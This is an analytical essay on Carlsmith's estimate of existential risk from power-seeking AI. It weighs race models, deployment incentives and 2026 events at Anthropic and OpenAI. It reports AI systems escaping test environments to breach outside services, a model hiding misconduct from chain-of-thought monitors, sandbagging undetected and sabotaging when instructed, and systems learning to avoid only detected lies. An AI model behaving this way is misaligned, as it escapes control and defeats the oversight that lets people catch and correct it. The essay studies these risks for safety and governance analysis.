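Premise 2 is that people will want APS systems, and premise 3 is that tempting but unsafe ones will be easier to build than safe ones. Both can be true even if nobody deploys an APS system. Premise 4 does require deployment, because misaligned systems must be in use and doing great harm. The threshold is $1 trillion in damage, which can be the total from many separate incidents. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, while the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

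Carlsmith reasons from the earlier premises that if people have strong incentives to build APS systems, and the misaligned ones are tempting and comparatively easy to make, developers are probably already building some. His other reasons for a high credence are almost all about institutions. He expects many actors with very different levels of caution, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He is equally pessimistic about making actors account for the harm they impose on others, especially as the greatest harm would fall on future generations. He expects the less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the danger, and others to feel pressure to do the same "or get left behind".

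This passage contains all four ingredients from the previous section. Demand enters through premise 2, and externalities, rivalry and the number of actors appear by name or description. But Carlsmith gives one number for all four together. In his account, the careless actors move first, for their own reasons, and the careful ones follow under pressure. An agreement among the careful actors would therefore not stop the careless ones, as with the reckless newcomer discussed earlier.

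Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 are partly institutional as well. He expects early "warning shots", in which developers catch weaker systems lying to people or trying to break out of test environments. Premise 4 can be true only if the world fails to respond adequately. He also thinks a failure on this scale would do so much damage that companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent it.

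But Carlsmith doubts that warning shots would be enough, for two reasons. First, a developer who punishes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. The system then looks repaired, and a more capable system can better predict what its developers will notice, so warning shots could become rarer while the fault remains. Second, some actors would understand the warning and go ahead anyway. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem decades later. Carlsmith admits that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make a response more likely.

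This premise depends much more on structural factors than premise 3 does. A reader who shared all of Carlsmith's views about machine learning but trusted governments to act together could reasonably give it a probability far below 65%.

### The alignment tax

Premise 5 is that people permanently fail to stop misaligned AI systems that are already seeking power. Carlsmith calls this contest between AI systems and humans "competition for power". It would take place even if only one company had ever built an APS system, so it is not evidence that his estimate depends on a race between developers.

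Competition enters through the alignment tax, which is the extra money, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts to build the safer version of a system. When the tax is high and coordination is weak, careful actors are at a disadvantage against careless ones. Carlsmith points out that these careful actors include people using aligned AI systems to defend themselves against misaligned ones.

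Suppose misaligned systems are breaking into banks, and the banks can buy AI defences. The safe kind needs twice as much computing power as a kind that nobody has properly checked, so a bank that buys the safe kind gets half as much protection for its money. A bank that buys the other kind is better protected this month, but it has put one more possibly misaligned system in charge of something important. If enough banks do this, their response to the break-ins adds to the problem of misaligned AI.

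The size of the tax depends on engineering, and the harm it does depends on institutions. If the safe defences cost no more than the unsafe ones, competition would give banks no reason to choose the unsafe ones. If the tax is high but the law requires every bank to use safe defences, no bank loses customers by doing so. Banks would still be at some disadvantage against misaligned attackers, which don't bear the tax or obey the law. Better coordination therefore helps with premise 5, but a technical advance that lowered the tax would help banks against both their rivals and the attackers.

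The same chapter contains the report's most hopeful material. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign agreements or ban whole classes of automated systems. Carlsmith gives examples of restraint that a simple analysis of incentives might not have predicted. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have guessed in 1950, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to react, or misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment and act only when they are likely to win. He concludes that an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of three underlying causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to deploy anyway, and the number of actors able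 to take the risk.

Premise 6 does not depend on competition. It would be false if the AI systems created a good future, which is a question about value. Carlsmith says he has not thought about it very much.

### Net judgements

Carlsmith's estimate assumes both a competitive race and forces that restrain it. Regulation, legal liability and public backlash count against premise 3, and regulation and market pressure count against premise 4. In the chapter on deployment, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also notes that pharmaceutical firms gain a lot from being first to market but don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts have kept minimum safety standards high enough. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether the same will be true of AI.

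Carlsmith's credences on premises 3 to 5 therefore each reflect pressures in both directions, and he does not publish how much weight he gives them. Two forecasters could both give premise 3 a credence of 40% for different reasons. One might think it would be 70% without liability and regulation. The other might think it would be only 45% without them, since alignment is hard anyway and companies are fairly careful. If a government abolished liability for AI developers, the first forecaster should raise the estimate sharply and the second hardly at all, but the report does not show which of them Carlsmith is closer to.

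### Hadshar's empty cell

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) concentrates on the AI systems themselves. She examined the published evidence that they will develop the wrong goals and seek power, and interviewed six researchers who work on the risk. She found strong evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals, and weaker evidence that they learn wrong goals from correct instructions. For power-seeking, she found strong theoretical arguments but, at the time, no convincing real-world example. Her overall verdict was "concerning but inconclusive".

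A table in an appendix sets Carlsmith's premises beside the claims that Hadshar uses. It lists no counterpart to premise 2, which concerns strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. The scope of her review does not fully explain the gap, because the table has entries for timelines and human disempowerment, and she did not systematically review the evidence on those either.

Hadshar's claims also omit the structural parts of the other premises. Her counterpart to premise 3 is that some capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals, with no mention of whether anyone would find such systems attractive to deploy. For premise 4, she claims that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power, but leaves out the deployment and the trillion dollars of damage. She warns that her claims are closely related to Carlsmith's premises but not identical.

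An advantage of her version is that researchers can test claims about goals and power-seeking in a laboratory, which they can't do for claims about international coordination in 2060. But it goes from systems that seek power to the disempowerment of humanity without a separate step in which people give those systems influence.

Hadshar returns to deployment when she discusses the evidence, observing that a badly specified goal could do large-scale harm only if the fault were subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting. She also discusses a system that learned from its training images to treat a ruler as a sign of a malignant tumour. It fails on more varied images, and people are unlikely to deploy systems that fail so plainly. Both remarks restate the condition that a misaligned system must look attractive, and in both, the buyer's caution protects people only against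 obvious faults.

Part of her technical case is also in dispute. Carlsmith and Hadshar both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith notes that most people never try to build a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so their apparent lack of interest in power may only be a lack of easy opportunities. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies to arguments of this kind that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 are much less likely than Carlsmith thinks, and a reckless race would mostly produce systems that fail in ways other than seeking power. Carlsmith himself lists this part of the argument among those where his abstractions are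 most likely to mislead.

### Technical, structural and mixed

None of the six premises is purely structural. Premise 1 is technical, and premise 6 is a value judgement. Premise 2 combines a technical claim about which systems can do valuable work with an economic claim that people will pay for it, but it does not depend on rivalry. Premises 3, 4 and 5 combine technical reasons with structural ones, namely rivalry and weak coordination. Technical reasons dominate in premise 3 and structural ones in premise 4, while the alignment tax links the two in premise 5.

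Most of Carlsmith's doubt is about the mixed premises (3, 4 and 5), which multiply to about 10%, while premises 1, 2 and 6 multiply to 49%. All three mixed premises also depend on coordination. With good coordination, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive, fewer actors would deploy them, and people would find it easier to stop any that were deployed anyway. If better coordination lowered each of the three by a quarter, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%. The same arithmetic applies to a breakthrough in alignment techniques, which would also affect all three.

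Carlsmith does not estimate how large either effect would be. He never gives the credences he would hold if developers had no rivals, or if states had a treaty that worked. He also lists both externalities and poor coordination as reasons for pessimism about premise 4 without indicating which worries him more, although a liability law might address the first and do little about the second. A reader who wants his estimate for a world without a race would have to supply three numbers that he did not publish.

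## Why a developer might deploy a system it suspects is misaligned

Estimating takeover risk in a world without a race requires a view on why a developer would deploy a misaligned system. Carlsmith suggests that the developer might be deceived, be overconfident, or knowingly deploy it anyway. Competition plays a different part in each case.

### Three routes to deployment

Something has to make the system worth deploying, usually demand and sometimes rivalry. The table shows what else each route needs.

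| Route | Externality | Rivalry | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived developer | Not needed | Not needed, but can shorten testing | Not needed, but gives deception more chances |
| Overconfident developer | Not needed | Not needed, but can shorten testing | Not needed, but the most optimistic developer deploys first |
| Knowing developer | Enough, if demand is strong | Enough, if the fear of losing is strong | Not needed, but makes a reckless developer more likely |

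Extra testing time helps against a deceptive system only if the tests can detect the deception. Carlsmith points out that a child's lies are much easier to spot than those of an adult far cleverer than oneself.

Overconfidence is more dangerous when there are many developers, even if they don't fear one another. Suppose the true danger is 10%, and ten developers with similar systems estimate it independently, some at 20% and one at 2%. If each deploys when its estimate is below 3%, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the one that deploys. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

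A developer that suspects its system is misaligned has reason to deploy it only if the gain is large or the harm would fall on others. Such an externality can be enough, as with the monopolist in the earlier calculation, and so can competition. But even a developer that had no rivals and counted everyone's losses might accept a small risk of disaster to stop a terrible pandemic.

These routes overlap because suspicion comes in degrees. A company that estimates the risk at 2% when its own evidence supports 20% is knowingly taking a risk and also underestimating it.

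### Beliefs and payoffs

In explaining deployment decisions, Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about a system from what they stand to gain or lose. He imagines people at a company or government who have a misaligned system and can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for evidence, how good their tools are, how closely the real world will resemble their tests, and whether people in the field have seen such failures before.

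A developer might deploy a system it suspects is misaligned for profit, power, prestige, or the thrill of discovery, or to solve social problems, keep up with a competitor, or stop someone else from deploying first. Only the last two motives require a rival, although people who want power for their country usually have one in mind. Some of these gains don't depend on alignment. A company can earn money for years from a system that will eventually turn on it, or it may expect to contain any trouble. The reasons not to deploy are the risk of lost sales, lawsuits, and regulation, danger to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for other people.

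The right remedy depends on what the developer believes. Better tests help a developer that is deceived or overconfident, but they do little about one that already suspects its system is misaligned and wants to deploy it anyway. Liability and agreements between rivals change the incentives to deploy, but they help a developer that sincerely believes its system is safe only by giving it a reason to check more carefully.

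Unreliable products, such as a cleaning robot that kills cats, do not sell, and Carlsmith thinks even very incautious developers will test a system extensively. But a misaligned system that does excellent work in testing will pass easily, and its usefulness makes it harder for the developer to decide against deploying it.

Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to deploy such a system with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they don't care about being helpful and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. Carlsmith expects people to start using them in ways that give them influence outside the laboratory. During a pandemic, there would be strong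 pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Some politicians would use them to win elections, and those who refused would lose. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated at first, they would gradually get more opportunities to take power.

In this story, most of the incentive to use the chimpanzees comes from demand, and rivalry adds to it. People would want the vaccine even if only one laboratory in the world had the chimpanzees. The weak point is the step from using the chimpanzees' ideas to giving them influence. A cautious laboratory could keep the chimpanzees locked up, have human scientists check the vaccine and release only the formula. That would work less well for running a company or fighting a war, where checking every decision would remove much of the benefit.

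### Small risks that add up

Carlsmith acknowledges that his comparison with climate change is imperfect because a serious AI failure could quickly kill the people who caused it. But one deployment may add only slightly to the danger, and people have often risked their lives for money, glory, an ideology or a scientific discovery.

Small risks can become large when many people take them. If each deployment has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, a hundred deployments have a 63% chance of causing at least one. But if all hundred systems rely on the same safety method, and the only danger is a 1% chance that the method is faulty, the total risk stays at 1%. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different systems may be correlated in this way. He also describes a disaster in which the misbehaviour of many systems adds up, although none could have caused a catastrophe alone.

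The comparison with carbon has another weakness. Almost everyone emits carbon, while very few organisations can build a frontier AI system, and a small group is easier to monitor and bargain with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though having a programme is far from being able to build such a system. But Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build these systems, more and more will be able to unless someone actively prevents it. And even if only a few companies build the systems, millions of customers may decide how much to trust them with.

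### When knowing the danger is not enough

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that the incentive to deploy an AI system would not reliably disappear even if everybody knew the system could cause human extinction. On her account, people who care about avoiding extinction might still deploy it if they value their other interests enough to accept a small addition to the risk.

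In one example, someone can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that spending money on such AI systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and cares about this. But one legal bill makes very little difference, so the client picks the AI lawyer. In another example, a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the model she is about to deploy is the first dangerous one. She values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as her career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career. Calling off the project would harm her more than that, so she deploys the model.

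Rivals can strengthen the incentive to deploy. In an example with invented numbers, an executive will earn $500,000 by deploying a system that she thinks adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, but she would give up $800,000 to remove a risk of that size.

| Situation | Her gain | Risk she adds | What she would pay to avoid it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $800,000 | Holds back |
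| No rival, and she cares half as much | $500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $400,000 | Deploys |
| A rival is 75% likely to deploy the same system if she does not | $500,000 | 1 in 4,000 | $200,000 | Deploys |

The executive in the second row deploys even though she has no competitor, because the other eight billion people have no part in her decision. If each of them would pay just $1 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, they would together pay $8 billion to stop her. In the third row, the executive would hold back if she could be sure that her rival would too.

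The calculation in the third row works only if the rival's deployment would replace hers. If the rival will deploy whatever she does, and the two systems could fail independently, deploying hers still adds nearly one in a thousand to the total risk, raising it from one in a thousand to about two. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a poor excuse when each new system adds its own danger, though it is a good one when the other developer would cause the same disaster or when disaster is already certain.

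Grace thinks such situations would be common partly because, in many scenarios, the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, and people tend to care much less about future strangers than about themselves. If the danger were only months away, the executive's own life would be at stake and she might want far more than $500,000. If the danger were public knowledge, employees, investors, voters and governments could stop her. The argument shows that knowing about the danger may not be enough to prevent a deployment, but it doesn't show how often these other groups would fail to stop one.

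### A race in equations

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled mathematically how developers give up safety for speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

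A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If there are *n* teams and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

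*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as more teams compete, because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win. Safety also falls as enmity between teams rises. It increases with μ, the spread of capabilities, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which matters less when capabilities vary widely.

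When all capabilities are public, the most capable team bases its safety level on the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the two best teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.6. The leader can raise its safety level only to 0.4, because that lowers its score to 2.6, which the runner-up could match by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If the runner-up's capability were 1.5, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

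The table gives the probability of disaster for several versions of the race, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 teams, μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 2 teams, μ = 10, *e* = 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
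| 5 teams, μ = 10, *e* = 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but the middle column of the last two rows shows an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. More information also increases the danger, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

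In every version, the teams give up safety but finish in the same order as they would if everyone took full precautions, with the most capable team winning.

The model can't measure how much of the real danger comes from competition, because it includes no other source of danger. A team without rivals would gain nothing by being careless, so it would choose complete safety. It is never in a hurry to earn money or willing to ignore harm to outsiders. It also knows exactly how safe its system is, so nobody in the model is deceived or overconfident.

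### Luck, laggards and losers

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. Their model has two states and a parameter called decisiveness, which controls how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 points wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect assumed infinite decisiveness.

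More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart tend to compete less hard, while states that learn they are close reduce safety sharply. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, so in other races it is safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. Whether rival AI developers should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth, which nobody has measured.

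Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's technology can cause a disaster. These races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety becomes a public good and each state is tempted to rely on the other's caution. This case seems closer to AI, where a company in second place can still deploy its system.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, also considers timing. States can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or if the laggard is much weaker, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys before it understands the technology well, because this is its best chance of winning. In that case, a close race can be safer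 than one with a clear leader.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it instead of a weaker, safer version. Stafford and colleagues find that further improvements reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough. A partial advance in alignment could similarly lead several companies to risk deploying a system that nobody would have deployed before.

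In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This fits the prediction about capable laggards, but the game was simplified, and players had no company, regulator or reputation to consider.

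### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Carlsmith says drug companies don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers keep safety standards up. His explanation follows *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. They think these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and even its developer may not know. Many of the victims of a failure may never have bought the product. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. If progress is very fast, a developer could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts have time to react.

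They also question whether AI developers will always want to be first. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries this has been worth more than a head start. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Boeing lost heavily from the 737 MAX crashes, but the threat of such losses hadn't stopped it from deploying the aircraft. A large penalty deters a company only if the company expects the failure, so it has less effect on an overconfident one. Customers and institutions could also penalize Boeing only because the crashes had left them intact. After a successful AI takeover, nobody would be able to cancel an order or bring a lawsuit. The Boeing example is therefore better evidence that markets will punish early, limited failures than that they will prevent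 a takeover.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still normal technologies. They accept that AI arms races might happen, but think each will be confined to a particular sector and should be dealt with by regulating that sector. On this view, transport regulators can respond to a race between makers of self-driving cars by requiring safety features such as a working emergency brake, without needing a theory of superintelligence.

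That argument is a strong reply to the idea that competition must always drive safety down. It is less convincing for a system that a company uses to run its own AI research, because that work may have no established regulator and its dangers can spread to every other sector. National regulators also have little power over a race between states. The argument is more reassuring if AI continues to spread through society sector by sector, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

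### When restraint pays

Companies can also restrain themselves if enough of them expect the others to do the same. Askell and colleagues analyse this with a game in which each of two developers is either careful or careless. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs in an invented version of the game.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 10 | 2 |
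| **Developer is careless** | 8 | 4 |

If the developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above one half. Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from a game of this kind. Developers are more likely to be careful if they trust each other more, gain more when both are careful, lose less when only they are careful, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or do worse when both are careless.

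Changing the payoffs can make trust unnecessary or useless. If a liability law takes 2 points from a careless developer in either column, being careful is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will be careful too. If the prize for being first raises the 8 to 13, being careless is better no matter what the rival does. In that case a promise from the rival to be careful doesn't help, and only something that changes the payoffs does, such as an enforceable agreement.

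*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) face payoffs like those in the first table. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack to stop the project. The technology would also have to advance extremely fast to give that advantage, which is when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. States that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint to winning. The argument depends on leaders sharing this view of the risks. A government that thinks it can control the system and avoid a war may still value winning at 13.

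A leader might also offer a laggard knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

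Industries sometimes enforce their own safety standards. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a safety programme in the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful penalties. AI companies would also have to agree on what counts as careful when nobody can reliably measure how safe a system is. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may break such an agreement unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety.

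## What developers did when their systems misbehaved

In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each found that some of their own systems had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Each company had to decide what to stop, for how long, and what to release afterwards. If the pessimistic deployment premises are right, we would expect developers in that position to resume work quickly and cite their rivals as the reason. Both companies did some of this, but they also held back in some ways even when it put them at a disadvantage, as we would expect if the premises are too pessimistic.

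### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprints the original commitment to temporarily stop training more powerful models if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

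Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the company's change in policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its policy in response to competition it expected.

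An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
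| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0 it meant roughly that a model could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

None of the three promises covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models and one of them has weak protections. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because the careless company can't make a strong argument for safety. Carlsmith expects a similar case, in which the careless actors move first.

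Anthropic has since softened the text, adding in April 2026 that it might pause in other situations too. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intention, and the company described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

The July version also has rules for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add little to dangers other developers will create anyway. If Anthropic relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the decision. These rules make the argument harder to use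 casually, but they also formally permit the company to use it.

People who followed the change disagree about how large it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the new version, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that a company that had meant its pledge to be conditional could have written it that way, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

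The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic could always have carried on despite inadequate safeguards, but under the old policy it would have had to amend a public promise at that point, and employees and journalists would have noticed. Now it can carry on without amending anything.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes a second justification for the rewrite, besides competition, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause. A developer without rivals would also have had some of that incentive, because a pause would delay its revenue.

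The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's rewrite is direct evidence that rivalry can lead a company to loosen a safety commitment, because Anthropic gives rivalry as its reason. It is weaker evidence about deployment, since Anthropic was revising a promise about future models, not releasing a model it believed to be misaligned. Anthropic also continued to pause some work after the rewrite. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security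 efforts*, it reported halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### OpenAI's halts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, which it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

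OpenAI stopped four pieces of work between July and the end of September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its latest models, including Astra | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | To set stricter safety and security requirements first | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
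| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still missing from OpenAI's list of releases in early November |

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The first halt was partial. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". By 18 August, the company was running smaller training jobs and evaluations again.

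Even so, these halts count against the view that a leading developer will always continue. OpenAI delayed its largest run, probably the work a company in a race would most want to protect. It voluntarily told the US government its plans, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

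OpenAI presented competition as a reason for urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who spoke at the briefing on the new safety measures of an urgent need to advance and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". If others will soon have similar systems, a developer has a reason to build defences carefully, but also a reason not to stop for long.

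The halts are compatible with a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take as much time for safety as its lead allows, so a company that believes it is two months ahead can pause for two weeks. Anthropic was also holding back some of its training that summer, which reduced what OpenAI stood to lose by pausing. The attack was public, and its victims were identifiable and might sue. Carlsmith lists liability and backlash among the forces that restrain developers, and both would have pushed OpenAI towards a pause whether or not its leaders cared about takeover.

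OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, is the best evidence against Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. OpenAI had a product, a planned release date and test results suggesting a problem with the system's behaviour, and it held the product back. The premises are about this kind of decision. But the fault showed up in testing, so the case can't show what a company does about a fault that its tests miss.

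### The release of Astra

OpenAI had decided differently about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. By then the company had spent several weeks strengthening its protections, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

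OpenAI published mostly encouraging results about Astra's behaviour. It built a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, which gave a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried it. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

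Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

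OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that it knowingly deployed a misaligned system. The company reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the model it replaced, and being able to hide misconduct is different from tending to commit it. But OpenAI released the model while one of its ways of catching misalignment was getting weaker. If the release was a mistake, overconfidence or deception would explain it better than a conscious decision to accept a misaligned system.

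The two sets of results are also hard to interpret together. The fall from 56% to zero could mean that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem, or that Astra learned to recognise this sort of test and avoid only the misbehaviour that gets caught, as Carlsmith feared. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every situation and that a model may behave differently when it notices a test. But a recent OpenAI study found that models prone to thinking about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Awareness of testing can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

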